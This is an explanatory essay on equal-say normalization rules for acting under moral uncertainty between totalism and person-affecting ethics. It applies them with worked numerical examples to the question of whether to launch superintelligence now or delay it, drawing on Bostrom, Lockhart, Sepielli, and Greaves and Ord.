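# Equal-Say Rules for Weighing Totalism Against Person-Affecting Ethics in Decisions About the Pace of AI

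## The choice about AI pace and the two theories that disagree about it

Equal-say rules are procedures for making decisions when someone is unsure which of several moral theories is true. Moral theories can differ in the units they use for the value of options. Equal-say rules put these values on one scale so that theories the person finds equally credible have equal influence on the decision. Economists first met a similar problem when they tried to compare how strongly different people want things, and philosophers took it up later. The rules matter most when far more is at stake under one theory than under its rival, as in the decision about how fast humanity should build advanced artificial intelligence (AI).

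### Launching sooner or later

In *Optimal Timing for Superintelligence*, the philosopher Nick Bostrom (2026) describes a choice between launching superintelligence soon and delaying it, both of which are risky. Superintelligence is AI that far surpasses people at almost every intellectual task, though Bostrom declines to define it exactly. If developers build it soon and it works as people hope, it might speed up medicine enough to cure most diseases and reverse aging. About 170,000 people die every day, roughly 62 million a year, and an early launch might save many of them. It might also kill everyone. The launch risk is the probability that launching superintelligence at a given date kills everyone, and the main argument for delay is that safety researchers could use the extra time to lower that probability.

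Bostrom compares humanity to a heart patient deciding when to have dangerous surgery. A better surgeon may become available, but the disease could kill the patient during the wait. Eliezer Yudkowsky and Nate Soares, to whom Bostrom is partly replying, regard disaster as almost certain and want a global ban on building powerful AI systems. Both sides simplify by speaking of a single launch. Developers may release these systems gradually, but Bostrom expects the same trade-off in that case.

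Much of this dispute is about how high the launch risk is today and how fast it would fall. People who agreed on those facts could still disagree about delay, because they disagree about whose lives count.

### Totalism and person-affecting views

Totalism is the view that one outcome is better than another if it has more total welfare, which is the sum of how well life goes for everyone who ever lives. Possible future people count in full, so adding a happy life raises the total just as improving an existing life does.

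Part of totalism's appeal comes from cases in which a choice affects who will exist. The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *The Repugnant Conclusion* describes two such cases from Derek Parfit. One woman is pregnant and can take a treatment that prevents a handicap in her child. Another woman, not yet pregnant, can avoid the same handicap only by postponing her pregnancy, and she will then have a different child. Most people think the second woman has as much reason to wait as the first has to accept the treatment, although waiting benefits no particular child. Totalism explains this easily, since the outcome with the healthier child contains more welfare, whoever that child is.

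One objection to totalism is that it implies what Parfit named the Repugnant Conclusion. If only total wellbeing matters, then for any population of very happy people, some vastly larger population whose lives are all barely worth living would be better.

On a person-affecting view, what matters is the welfare of people who exist or will exist anyway, and the fact that an extra person would be happy is no reason to create them. The philosopher Jan Narveson's slogan for this was "We are in favor of making people happy, but neutral about making happy people." Elliott Thornley, in *A Fission Problem for Person-Affecting Views*, traces the view's appeal to two claims that many find obvious. The first is that one outcome can be better than another only if it is better for somebody, and the second is that existing cannot be better for a person than never existing. Defenders of the second claim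 argue that if existing were better for someone, never existing would have to be worse for that same person, but then there would be no person for it to be worse for.

These views have problems of their own. Together, the two claims imply that Parfit's second woman does nothing worse by having the less healthy child, because that child would otherwise not exist. Some versions avoid this conclusion by treating the two possible children as counterparts. Versions also differ over who counts as extra. Presentists count everyone not yet alive, while necessitarians count everyone whose existence depends on the choice. Most defenders add that the misery of an extra life would count against creating it, though its happiness would not count in favor. Thornley, who rejects all of these views, also notes that philosophers have not settled how to extend them to choices under risk, and the choice about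 AI involves a great deal of risk.

Thornley illustrates the disagreement with a gift of $4,500. A malaria charity would use it to save a child who will live another 70 good years. A charity that works against nuclear war would use it to raise the chance that humanity survives the century by one in ten quadrillion. If survival would lead to a hundred quadrillion good lives of 70 years each, the expected gain from the second gift is ten lives, or 700 years, so a totalist should prefer it. A natural reply is that almost all of those 700 years belong to people who do not exist and need never exist.

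Delay can divide the two theories for the same reason. Suppose a ten-year delay lowers the launch risk by one percentage point. On a person-affecting view, the expected gain is one percent of about eight billion lives, or 80 million, while up to 620 million people die waiting, so launching now is better. (The 620 million figure favors launching, since it assumes that an early launch would succeed and would have saved all of them.) A totalist also counts future lives, and one percent of Thornley's hundred quadrillion lives is a quadrillion, which far exceeds 620 million, so waiting is better. If the delay cut the risk by ten points instead, the person-affecting gain would be 800 million lives and both theories would favor waiting. The break-even risk reduction is about eight percentage points on the person-affecting view and about six in a billion on the totalist view. The choice depends on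 the moral theory throughout the very wide range between those figures.

In 2003, Bostrom showed that, from an impersonal standpoint, even very long delays to technology can be worthwhile if they lower the risk of extinction. His 2026 paper adopts the person-affecting standpoint, and its timing model usually favors short delays or none. In a preface to that paper, he warns that other important factors bear on which timeline is best all things considered.

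### Deciding without knowing which theory is true

A reader who is drawn to both theories faces moral uncertainty, which is uncertainty about basic moral principles rather than about facts such as the launch risk. The literature suggests that this uncertainty is unlikely to be resolved soon. In *Population axiology*, Greaves (2017) reviews the known theories of how to rank populations, including totalist and person-affecting ones, and finds serious objections to each. Mathematical proofs show that no theory can satisfy all the conditions that people find compelling, so choosing a theory seems to mean choosing which intuition to give up.

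Some philosophers, including Brian Weatherson, Elizabeth Harman and Brian Hedden, think this uncertainty has no bearing on what a person ought to do. The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *Moral Decision-Making Under Uncertainty* surveys their position, which is called externalism. They think that what a person ought to do depends on the true moral principles, whatever the person believes about them. This view is hard to apply because nobody can look up the true principles.

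A simpler response is to act on whichever theory one finds most credible, but this can permit choices that seem reckless. Suppose someone is 49 percent confident that the animals of a certain species matter morally, and could give a human a tiny benefit by harming those animals massively. The theory this person finds most credible permits the harm, even though much more is at stake if the animals matter than if they don't.

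To take account of stakes, philosophers use two quantities. Credence is a degree of belief between 0 and 1, here in a moral theory. Choiceworthiness is the strength of the reasons for an option according to one moral theory. Maximizing expected choiceworthiness means choosing the option with the highest credence-weighted sum of choiceworthiness across theories. For an option A and theories T₁, T₂ and so on, the sum is:

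EC(A) = C(T₁) × CW₁(A) + C(T₂) × CW₂(A) + …

Here C(T₁) is the credence in the first theory and CW₁(A) is the choiceworthiness of A on that theory.

The formula is the standard rule for decisions under factual uncertainty, with moral theories in place of possible states of the world. William MacAskill, Krister Bykvist and Toby Ord defend this use of the rule in *Moral Uncertainty* (2020) with the case of Sophie, who is sure that she ought not to eat any animal that is a person but unsure whether chickens are persons. She can't tell whether her doubt is factual (what can chickens experience?) or moral (which capacities make something a person?). If the two kinds of doubt called for different decision rules, she might need to find out which kind she had before she could decide whether to eat chicken. That seems bizarre, so they conclude that one rule should cover both kinds.

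Here is the formula at work on the choice about AI. The numbers are invented, and the decision-maker leans toward the person-affecting view.

| Option | Person-affecting view (credence 0.7) | Totalism (credence 0.3) |
|---|---|---|
| Launch now | 5 | 1 |
| Delay | 2 | 4 |

The expected choiceworthiness of launching now is 0.7 × 5 + 0.3 × 1 = 3.8. The expected choiceworthiness of delay is 0.7 × 2 + 0.3 × 4 = 2.6, so the advice is to launch.

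### The unit problem

The problem is that many theories measure choiceworthiness on an interval scale, as a thermometer measures temperature. The step from 20 to 30 degrees Celsius is twice the step from 15 to 20, and it is also twice as large in Fahrenheit. But 20 degrees is not twice as hot as 10, because the zero point and the size of a degree are conventions. Similarly, only the ratios of differences between options have meaning within such a theory. Multiplying all of its numbers by the same positive constant, or adding the same constant to all of them, does not change the theory they represent.

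Adding a constant to all of a theory's numbers doesn't change the gap between the options. If both totalist numbers in the table rise by 100, each option gains 30 points of expected choiceworthiness, so launching still leads by 1.2.

Multiplying a theory's numbers, however, can change the advice. If we write totalism's numbers as 1,000 and 4,000 instead of 1 and 4, launching now scores 3.5 + 300 = 303.5 and delay scores 1.4 + 1,200 = 1,201.4, so the advice switches to delay. Yet totalism has not changed. It still ranks delay above launching, and a shorter delay that was halfway between them before (at 2.5) is still halfway between them (at 2,500). The decision-maker has not become more confident in totalism either. Any multiplier above seven thirds would have switched the advice.

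The unit problem is that the formula needs a common unit for the two theories, and neither theory supplies one. Cotton-Barratt, MacAskill and Ord (2020), in *Statistical normalization methods in interpersonal and intertheoretic comparisons*, point out that economists have the same difficulty with people. We may know how much Alice prefers coffee to tea relative to her other preferences, and how much Bob prefers beer to vodka relative to his, but no amount of such information shows whether her preference is twice as strong as his. The paper's moral example compares totalism with the view that average welfare is what counts. A policy that halves average welfare and quadruples the population is wrong on the average view, but refusing it is wrong on totalism, and it is hard to see even how to begin working out which wrong is greater.

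One remedy is to find a judgment that two theories share and use it as the yardstick, but this can fail because the resulting exchange rate may change from case to case. MacAskill, Bykvist and Ord test it on utilitarianism, which adds up welfare, and prioritarianism, which gives extra weight to the worse-off, represented here by taking the square root of each person's years of life. Both theories imply that saving two people in identical circumstances is twice as good as saving one. Suppose a drug would give each patient nine more years. If the patients are 16, saving one more of them is worth 9 utilitarian units and √25 − √16 = 1 prioritarian unit, so one prioritarian unit equals nine utilitarian ones. If they are 64, the prioritarian value is √73 − √64, or about 0.54, and the exchange rate becomes roughly 17 to one. (They round 0.54 to 0.5 and get 18.)

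Several philosophers, including Hedden, see the unit problem as a reason to abandon expected choiceworthiness. MacAskill, Bykvist and Ord argue instead that some pairs of theories do share a unit, and that a decision-maker still needs a principled way to proceed when a pair does not.

### Swamping and equal say

With totalism's numbers enlarged to 1,000 and 4,000, the formula would recommend delay to anyone whose credence in totalism exceeded about one in a thousand, even someone 99.8 percent sure of the person-affecting view. This problem, called swamping, is more troubling than the flipped verdict. It occurs when one theory settles the decision despite low credence because it assigns far larger stakes. The term comes from the philosopher Jacob Ross, who in 2006 discussed theories whose contribution to the expected value of one's options "swamps that of all other theories."

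Swamping can result from a reasonable choice of unit as well as a careless one. Totalism and person-affecting views seem to share a unit, since both value saving the life of someone now alive. Suppose they value it equally, and consider again the ten-year delay that lowers launch risk by one percentage point. The person-affecting view favors launching now by about 540 million lives, and totalism favors delay by about a quadrillion. The formula then favors delay for anyone whose credence in totalism is above roughly one in two million. Greaves and Ord, in *Moral uncertainty about population axiology*, show that this pattern is general, with growing numbers of lives pushing the formula toward totalism and its near relatives even at low credence.

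Whether that is an error is debatable. People do insure against unlikely disasters, and Ross thought one possible response was to accept the counterintuitive result. MacAskill, Bykvist and Ord observe that tiny probabilities of enormous outcomes cause similar problems when only the facts are uncertain, and they expect that whatever solves the problem there will mostly solve it here. The opposite worry is that, once the future is large enough, almost no shift in credence between the two theories would change the advice about AI, so moral reflection would make little practical difference.

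Equal say is the principle that theories held with equal credence should have equal influence on the decision. An equal-say rule sets the multiplier by a fixed procedure, so that it doesn't depend on an arbitrary unit or on how large the future might be. The procedure is normalization, which rescales the theories so that their numbers can be added. In the example, the simplest version would rescale each theory until the gap between launching now and delaying equals 1. Totalism gets the same rescaled numbers whether one starts from 1 and 4 or from 1,000 and 4,000. The person-affecting view then contributes 0.7 in favor of launching and totalism contributes 0.3 in favor of delay, so launching wins by 0.4. It would win by the same margin if totalists expected a future a million times larger.

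## The first equal-say rule: equal best and worst options, 1970 to 2013

Gracely posed the unit problem for this pair of theories in *On the noncomparability of judgments made by different ethical theories* (1996). He asked whether a small loss on a person-affecting theory matters more or less than a large loss of uncreated lives on total utilitarianism, which is totalism used as a guide to action. He thought the question had no answer. Ethical theories, he argued, rest on fundamentally different pictures of the moral world, so nobody can validly compare how strongly one theory supports an act with how strongly another opposes it.

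Calling one theory's loss "small" and another's "large" does not compare the two losses. A loss is small on a person-affecting theory if it is small relative to other harms to people who exist, and large on total utilitarianism if it is large relative to other changes in total welfare.

Gracely concluded that people should act on the most defensible theory, even when it only mildly supports an act that a less plausible theory strongly condemns. Someone 51 percent confident in a person-affecting view would then give totalism no weight, including in choices about human extinction. MacAskill, Bykvist and Ord report in *Moral Uncertainty* that John Broome called the obstacle "devastating" for accounts of decision-making under moral uncertainty, and that Parfit called it "fatal."

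### The zero-one rule

Economists had already found a way around the same obstacle for people. They can measure one person's preferences by her choices among gambles. Suppose Alice is indifferent between getting tea for certain and taking a gamble with a 30 percent chance of coffee and a 70 percent chance of water. Tea then lies 30 percent of the way from water to coffee on her scale. Bob's choices fix his scale in the same way, but the two scales still have no common unit.

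The zero-one rule stipulates how to compare different people's preferences. It assigns 0 to each person's worst option and 1 to their best, and places every other option in between according to that person's own scale. An economist can then add the numbers across people. The rule treats the distance from worst to best as the same for everyone, so a man who hardly cares what he drinks counts as much as a woman with a strong craving for coffee. Daniel Hausman argued in 1995 that no other rule was available if utility measures only the strength of preferences. Cotton-Barratt, MacAskill and Ord reject that claim in *Statistical normalization methods in interpersonal and intertheoretic comparisons*.

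In *Collective Choice and Social Welfare* (1970), Amartya Sen wrote that some people might think the zero-one rule fair, but that "there are other systems with comparable symmetry." His example also assigns 0 to each person's worst option, but makes the utilities of all the options sum to 1. Each person in effect has one point to hand out, and someone who likes two options almost equally has to split it between them. When everyone faces the same number of options, this rule gives everyone the same gap between their average option and their worst. Leicht (2023) proposed a similar rule for moral theories, in which each theory's choiceworthiness across the options adds up to a fixed total, much as each voter has a fixed number of votes to distribute under cumulative voting.

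### Lockhart's Principle of Equity among Moral Theories

Ted Lockhart brought the zero-one rule into ethics. In *Moral uncertainty and its consequences* (2000), he applied his principles to abortion, medical confidentiality and obligations to the poor. He wanted people to maximize "expected moral rightness", which is essentially expected choiceworthiness, so he needed a common unit.

His Principle of Equity among Moral Theories supplies one. In any given situation, the decision-maker should treat the best available option as equally right on every theory, and likewise the worst. Lockhart made one exception. If a theory ranks all the options equally, they all count as maximally right on that theory, which then has no effect on the choice. The principle is now usually called range normalization, because it makes the gap between best and worst option the same for every theory. In symbols, the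 rescaled choiceworthiness of an option A on a theory T is:

N(A) = (CW(A) − CW(worst)) / (CW(best) − CW(worst))

The rescaled numbers then go into the formula for expected choiceworthiness.

The earlier example compared launching AI now with a ten-year delay that lowers the launch risk by one percentage point. Adding a third option shows what the rule does. This option is a one-year delay that lowers the risk by half a point, on the guess that the easiest safety work comes first. It loses up to 62 million living people and saves an expected 40 million, a net loss of up to 22 million. Under totalism, it gains about half a quadrillion lives.

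| Option | Person-affecting view, lives compared with launching now | Totalism, lives compared with launching now | Person-affecting view, rescaled | Totalism, rescaled | Total at equal credence |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Launch now | 0 | 0 | 1 | 0 | 0.50 |
| One-year delay | −22 million | +0.5 quadrillion | 0.96 | 0.5 | 0.73 |
| Ten-year delay | −540 million | +1 quadrillion | 0 | 1 | 0.50 |

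The rule recommends the one-year delay, though neither theory ranks it first. This option secures half of what is at stake for totalism and loses only a twenty-fifth of what is at stake for the person-affecting view. If credence in totalism is below about 8 percent, the rule recommends launching now, and if it is above about 66 percent, the rule recommends the ten-year delay. As in the two-option case, a larger future would not change these thresholds. If the theories were not rescaled and a living person's life had the same value on both, a credence in totalism of about one in a million would be enough to favor the ten-year delay.

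### Equal say whatever the stakes

The philosopher Andrew Sepielli became the principle's most persistent critic. In his 2006 review of Lockhart's book, *Ted Lockhart, Moral Uncertainty and Its Consequences*, he objected that the principle requires people to treat theories equally even when the theories have different amounts at stake in the situation.

Suppose a government can either save one living person or lower by one percentage point the chance that humanity goes extinct two centuries from now. The second option helps nobody alive today, so a person-affecting view that counts only living people favors the first by one life. Totalism favors the second by roughly a quadrillion lives. Lockhart's rule rescales both gaps to 1, so an official who is 51 percent confident in the person-affecting view should save the one person. If that person would survive either way, the person-affecting view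 is indifferent, Lockhart's exception applies, and the same official should reduce the risk of extinction.

This objection to Lockhart's rule holds even if Gracely is right that stakes cannot be compared across theories, because it only compares stakes within one theory. On the person-affecting view alone, one life is a tiny stake beside the 540 million in the AI example. The rule ignores that difference because it treats each decision separately and scales up whatever gap it finds. This form of the rule prevents one theory from swamping another, but it also gives trivial stakes full weight, and there is no good answer to that objection.

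### Why the best and the worst?

Sepielli (2013), in *Moral uncertainty and the principle of equity among moral theories*, extended the attack, arguing among other things that the principle is arbitrary. He asked why anyone should equalize the maximum and the minimum rather than, say, the mean and the maximum. This applies Sen's point about fairness between people to moral theories.

In a choice between two options the charge has no practical force. The average is then exactly halfway between best and worst, so Lockhart's rule, Sen's alternative and the one in Sepielli's question all give the same advice. With three or more options they can diverge. Here is how they divide up the AI example, with the one-year delay winning at all the credences in between:

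| What the rule makes equal | Launch now if credence in totalism is | Delay ten years if credence in totalism is |
|---|---|---|
| Gap between best and worst (Lockhart) | below 8% | above 66% |
| Gap between average and worst (Sen) | below 6% | above 59% |
| Gap between best and average (Sepielli) | below 11% | above 73% |

Someone 62 percent confident in totalism should delay one year under Lockhart's rule and ten years under Sen's, and nothing in either moral theory explains the difference. But the choice between the two rules moves the thresholds by only several percentage points, while any of these kinds of rescaling moves the threshold for a ten-year delay from about one in a million to well over half.

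Lockhart can also offer a reason for preferring the extremes to averages, which depend on how finely someone divides up the options. Suppose the list includes launching on Monday and launching on Tuesday as separate options, though they are equally good on both theories. The credence in totalism needed for a ten-year delay then falls from 59 to 49 percent under Sen's rule and rises from 73 to 82 percent under the rule in Sepielli's question. Lockhart's threshold stays at 66 percent, since a duplicate changes neither the best option nor the worst.

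That is an advantage, but it doesn't show that the range measures how much a theory has at stake. A rule based only on the two extremes ignores how the other options are spread between them. *Statistical normalization methods in interpersonal and intertheoretic comparisons* gives two counterexamples that exploit this weakness, then uses axioms to try to answer the charge of arbitrariness.

### What happens when the options change

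According to Sepielli, another problem with looking only at the extremes is that the principle's ranking of two actions wrongly depends on which other actions are available.

Suppose someone adds a hundred-year delay to the AI example, and the extra ninety years bring no further reduction in launch risk. Nearly everyone now alive would die during the delay, so the person-affecting view puts the loss at about eight billion lives. Totalism ranks the hundred-year delay very slightly below the ten-year one, and the person-affecting view ranks it last by a wide margin, so nobody who holds either theory would choose it.

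Adding it still changes the advice. The person-affecting range grows from 540 million lives to eight billion, so the ten-year delay, which was the worst option on that view, now scores 0.93. With equal credence in the two views, its total is 0.97, against 0.75 for the one-year delay, and the rule switches from one year to ten. The credence in totalism needed for a ten-year delay falls from 66 to 11 percent, a much larger shift than any in the previous table. An official who wanted a longer delay could get it by adding an absurdly long one to the agenda.

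Changing the set of options also produces what Sepielli described as inconsistent assignments of moral value, even though neither moral theory changes. With three options, the rule treats 540 million lives on the person-affecting view as equal to a quadrillion on totalism, so one person-affecting life matches about 1.9 million totalist lives. Including the hundred-year delay lowers that figure to 125,000, and limiting the choice to launching now or waiting a year raises it to about 23 million.

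Exchange rates that shift from one decision to the next can leave a person worse off by every standard she accepts, which is the basis of Sepielli's objection that the principle can lead to dominated courses of action. A course of action is dominated, in the sense relevant here, when every theory she finds credible ranks some alternative above it. Suppose she divides her credence equally and faces the original three-option choice about AI, where the rule recommends the one-year delay. She then faces a choice about another technology that would save lives but might kill everyone:

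| Option for the second technology | Person-affecting view | Totalism |
|---|---|---|
| Permit now | 0 | 0 |
| Pause ten years | −600 million | +0.4 quadrillion |
| Pause a hundred years | −8 billion | +0.4 quadrillion |

The hundred-year pause again widens the person-affecting range, so the rule recommends pausing for ten years. If the effects of the two decisions add up, her choices lose 622 million lives on the person-affecting view and gain 0.9 quadrillion on totalism. If she had delayed AI for ten years and permitted the second technology, the loss would have been 540 million and the gain one quadrillion, which is better on both theories.

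Lockhart could accept that rankings depend on the menu. He wanted theories to have equal say in each situation, and a theory's stake in a situation depends on what can be done there. The dominated course of action is harder to live with, since the person loses on both of the theories she was trying to respect. She can avoid it by rescaling once, over every combination of the two decisions, because a single fixed exchange rate never selects a course that both theories rank below another. But this gives up the principle as Lockhart stated it, which applies to one situation at a time. (Cotton-Barratt, MacAskill and Ord later proved that every rule applied in this way can give advice that runs in a circle.)

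Sepielli considered a similar repair, in which the decision-maker compares theories over all conceivable situations, but thought it also had serious flaws. According to *Statistical normalization methods in interpersonal and intertheoretic comparisons*, one flaw is that, on many moral views, how choiceworthy an option is depends on what else is available, so there is no single list of conceivable options with a fixed value for each.

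### Fairness to theories

Lockhart defended his principle as a way of treating theories fairly, by assigning them equal stakes in every situation. This defense makes sense for the economists' version, because Alice and Bob have interests and either could complain if the rule ignored them. Totalism has no interests and loses nothing when people disregard it. Sepielli concludes in *Decision-Making under Moral Uncertainty* that moral theories are not the kind of thing anyone can treat fairly or unfairly.

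Lockhart's defenders can justify equal influence without the word "fair" by appealing to the decision-maker's own credences. If she finds two theories equally likely and cannot compare their stakes, she has no ground for letting either one prevail. This seems to answer the objection as stated.

It does not answer a deeper complaint in the same essay, where Sepielli calls Lockhart's solution "exogenous" because it imposes a comparison from outside instead of deriving one from the theories themselves. If value differences on two theories already compare in some way, the rule was not designed to capture that comparison. A person's reasons for action would also depend partly on which rescaling method she had picked, which seems irrelevant to what she ought to do.

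Sepielli wanted an endogenous solution, one based on features of the theories, and had proposed one in 2009. In his example, buying factory-farmed meat slightly raises farm workers' wages, but if mistreating animals is morally equivalent to mistreating people, it also subsidizes terrible cruelty. Someone unsure about animals can still be confident of a background ranking: raising wages harmlessly is a little better than buying a substitute for the meat, and buying the substitute is far better than subsidizing cruelty to humans. Buying the meat is equivalent to the harmless wage rise on one theory and to the subsidized cruelty on the other. Because both theories share the background ranking, Sepielli thought it could serve as a common scale.

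The essay concedes that this fails and credits Toby Ord and Brian Hedden with the refutation. Two theories can rank three options in the same order, and agree on how the gap between the first two compares with the gap between the last two, without the first gap being the same size on both theories. Assuming it is the same size leads to contradictions when the theories agree in this way about more than one set of three options, much as the exchange rate between utilitarianism and prioritarianism changed with the patients' age.

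Lockhart's best reply to the charge of exogeneity may therefore come from Gracely. If there is no fact about how stakes compare across theories, the principle cannot get the comparison wrong, and a procedure for choosing may be all that anyone can have. The reply is weaker for totalism and person-affecting views, which seem to share a unit. If a living person's life is worth the same on both, the true exchange rate is one to one, and the rule would override it with a rate of 1.9 million to one in the three-option example.

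## How totalism came to dominate the calculation, 2003 to 2017

The size of totalism's advantage at a one-to-one exchange rate depends on how many future lives are possible. Bostrom (2003) estimated this number in *Astronomical Waste*. Greaves and Ord later worked out what such numbers mean for someone unsure whether totalism is true.

### Delay and extinction for a totalist

Stars are burning fuel that nobody uses. An advanced civilization could use that energy to support people, so each year before humanity settles other star systems reduces the number of people who could ever live.

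Bostrom estimated how many potential lives are lost by delaying colonization of the Virgo Supercluster, the group of galaxies that includes our own, which he took to contain about 10¹³ (ten trillion) stars. If each star powered a planet-sized computer running 10⁴² operations per second, and simulating a human mind took 10¹⁷, the supercluster could support about 10³⁸ simulated people at a time. If each life lasted a century, each century of delay would lose 10³⁸ lives, or about 10²⁹ per second. He also gave a lower figure for readers who doubt that computers could host people. If an average star supported ten billion biological humans, each second of delay would lose more than ten trillion lives.

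Bostrom concluded that a totalist should care far more about safety than speed, even though these numbers seem to favor developing technology as fast as possible. Delay only postpones settlement, while extinction prevents it. Galaxies last for billions of years, so a delay of a few decades loses a tiny fraction of what humanity could have. He estimated that a delay of more than ten million years is worthwhile if it lowers by one percentage point the risk of extinction or of a disaster that leaves survivors but permanently and drastically curtails humanity's potential. If the settled galaxies would last a billion years, 1 percent of that is ten million years. At this rate, a ten-year delay is worthwhile if it lowers the risk by just one in a hundred million.

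The number of people per star doesn't affect this exchange rate, because a more crowded future raises the loss from delay and the loss from extinction in the same proportion. The rate depends on how long the future lasts and whether later years count as much as earlier ones. A totalist who discounted future welfare by 1 percent a year would accept only about one year of delay per percentage point of reduced extinction risk, though utilitarians commonly reject such discounting.

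### The person-affecting case

Bostrom also considered a person-affecting version of utilitarianism, on which extinction is bad only because it makes past or ongoing lives worse. If nobody now alive will live to see other stars settled, sudden extinction would shorten six billion lives by perhaps 40 years on average. He thought this would be a large disaster, but roughly on the scale of world poverty, hunger and disease, so preventing it would be very important but would not take priority over everything else.

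The stakes are higher if some living people might survive long enough to benefit from settlement, perhaps because of medical advances that halt aging. Bostrom thought it unwarranted to put the chance of such breakthroughs below about 1 percent, given how poor technological forecasts have been. The size of the benefit depends on whether extra resources keep improving a life. Bill Gates does not seem dramatically better off than many people of modest means, but future technology might turn resources into greater mental powers and billions of years of experience. If the value of those things doesn't diminish as people gain more of them, even a small chance of them is worth an enormous amount to people now alive.

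A person-affecting utilitarian has to balance two dangers. A catastrophe could kill everyone, but if progress is slow, living people will die of old age before the benefits arrive. Bostrom concluded that a person-affecting utilitarian should put more emphasis on speed than a totalist, who should choose safety whenever the two conflict.

### Greaves and Ord's limit argument

Bostrom told totalists and person-affecting utilitarians what each should do, but not what someone unsure between the two views should do. Greaves and Ord addressed that question in 2017. They compared theories of which outcomes are better, leaving aside other parts of morality such as rights, and used the formula for expected choiceworthiness to combine the theories.

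Their simplest scenario adds one person to a population without affecting anyone else. The new life is worth living but below the average.

| Theory | How it values a population | Value of adding the person, as the existing population grows |
|---|---|---|
| Totalism | Total welfare | A fixed gain |
| Average view | Average welfare | A loss that shrinks toward zero |
| Variable value views | Average welfare times a factor that rises with population size toward a ceiling | An amount that shrinks toward zero |
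| Presentism | Total welfare of past and present people | Zero |
| Necessitarianism | Total welfare of people who will exist whatever the choice | Zero |

Suppose existing people average 50 units of welfare and the newcomer would have 20. Adding the newcomer raises the total by 20 however many people there are. It lowers the average by nearly 3 units if ten people already exist, but by less than four billionths of a unit if eight billion do. Now suppose someone is 99 percent confident in the average view and 1 percent confident in totalism, and counts one unit of average welfare as equal to a million units of total welfare. Under the formula, she should still add the newcomer once the population exceeds about 150 million. A larger multiplier would raise this threshold but not remove it.

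Greaves and Ord therefore did not need to settle the exchange rate to make their argument. They described several ways of setting it, including a shared unit and a rescaling like Lockhart's. Theories may also already have values on a universal scale, in which case "totalism" names a family of theories that rank outcomes identically but have different amounts at stake. The limit argument works with any of these, provided the exchange rate stays the same as the population grows.

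In another scenario, closer to the choice about AI, a risky option slightly improves the lives of the present generation but creates some chance that no generation follows. The more future people there might be, the more strongly totalism favors the safe option, without limit. Presentism and necessitarianism favor the risky option by the present generation's gain, which is the same however many people might come later. With enough possible people, the formula therefore favors the safe option at any credence in totalism above zero. The same happens when the choice is whether present people should make sacrifices to found settlements on other planets.

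Once the formula switches to the option that totalism favors, adding more people never switches it back. Since the margin keeps growing, the argument also covers choices that have only a small chance of affecting how many people will live.

### How many people it takes

Greaves and Ord used a numerical example to see whether real populations are large enough. In it, living people's welfare has the same value on totalism and on a person-affecting view. They assumed that humanity can expect to last another million years with seven billion people in each century, or 70 trillion future lives. In the example, the present generation can lower the probability of imminent extinction by one in 100,000 if everyone gives up 0.1 percent of their lifetime welfare.

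The sacrifice is equivalent to seven million lives, and the expected gain is 700 million. Totalism therefore favors the sacrifice by 693 million lives and the person-affecting view opposes it by seven million, a ratio of 99 to one. Under the formula, anyone whose credence in totalism is above about 1 percent should make the sacrifice.

Greaves and Ord supposed that humanity could settle 100,000 planets for 200,000 years each, with a tenth of Earth's population on each planet and lives half as good. Achieving this would require a 10 percent cut in present people's quality of life for a century. The total gain in well-being would then be 100 million times the loss. These figures are very speculative, but even ten settlements lasting a thousand years each would produce a gain about 50 times the loss.

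In the earlier AI example, a ten-year delay lowers the launch risk by one percentage point. At this exchange rate, favoring delay requires a credence in totalism of 54 billion divided by the expected number of future lives.

| Expected future lives | Credence in totalism needed to favor the delay |
|---|---|
| 70 trillion (a million more years on Earth) | 1 in 1,300 |
| 100 quadrillion (Thornley's figure) | 1 in 2 million |
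| 10²³ (one century of a settled supercluster, on the lower estimate) | 1 in 2 trillion |

Person-affecting views have even less influence on the calculation when they are neutral. If creating a happy person affects nobody else, presentism assigns the act a value of zero, so even 99.9 percent credence in presentism does nothing to offset a 0.1 percent credence in totalism. *Moral Uncertainty*, by MacAskill, Bykvist and Ord, points out that someone who divides her credence this way will almost never treat an extra life as neutral, even though she is nearly certain that Narveson was right to be neutral about making happy people.

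### What the result needs

The argument applies only if theories are comparable and the decision-maker maximizes expected value, so anyone who agrees with Gracely can reject it. Greaves and Ord also leave out theories that don't rank some pairs of outcomes, rank outcomes in a circle, or rank them without measuring how much better one is than another.

The result also requires that no theory in the mix opposes totalism with stakes that grow as the population does. A "Reverse Total View," which values every outcome at minus its total welfare, would undermine the result, but nobody holds that view. Critical Level views, on which adding a person is good only if their welfare exceeds some fixed level above zero, are more serious rivals. Their stakes also grow without limit, so for large enough populations the formula usually follows a blend of the two theories. If someone has 40 percent credence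 in totalism and 10 percent in a view with a critical level of 10, the formula treats her as having 50 percent credence in a view with a critical level of 2. As long as future lives are above that level, she should still protect the future. If they are likely to be mediocre, or if she has a lot of credence in a very high critical level, the formula could instead imply that a large future is bad.

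Greaves and Ord doubt that any other plausible theory has opposing stakes that grow in this way, and they know of no plausible version of presentism or necessitarianism that would change their conclusions. But presentism and necessitarianism, as they state them, ignore the misery of extra people, which most defenders of person-affecting views do count. Suppose that one future life in a hundred is miserable, and as bad as the others are good. Every hundred future lives are then worth 98 on totalism and −1 on a view that counts the misery of extra people but not their happiness. This ratio stays the same however large the future is, so totalism would not prevail at credences below about 1 percent. The philosopher Teruji Thomas explains that this asymmetry between happiness and misery is difficult to reconcile with expected value theory, so it is not obvious that the formula can handle such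 views.

The result also assumes that the benefit to living people stays fixed while the future population grows. If living people might survive to share in the resources of a settled galaxy, as Bostrom suggested, their stake could grow too. More would still be at stake under totalism, but its advantage might have an upper limit.

### Is swamping a fault?

MacAskill, Bykvist and Ord think that swamping correctly reflects what is at stake. In *Moral Uncertainty*, they compare it with the physicist Edward Teller's worry, before the first atomic test, that the explosion might ignite the atmosphere and destroy the planet. Until physicists had done extensive calculations, this unlikely hypothesis would have dominated any estimate of the test's expected value, but that was no reason to think destroying the planet would be less bad than it seemed. Likewise, if totalism is true, extinction would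 be a loss of trillions of lives, and doubting totalism does not make that loss smaller.

The opposite reaction is that the method is partisan. It is meant to take every theory seriously, yet someone who is 98 percent confident in a person-affecting view will usually end up acting as a totalist on questions of human survival. Hedden made a similar complaint about average and total utilitarianism. If a unit of average welfare counts the same as a unit of total welfare, someone must be more than 99.99999999 percent confident in the average view to reject a policy that quadruples a population of six billion and halves its average happiness. Hedden thought this seemed "crazy." Lockhart compared his own rule to an election, where votes count equally however strongly voters feel.

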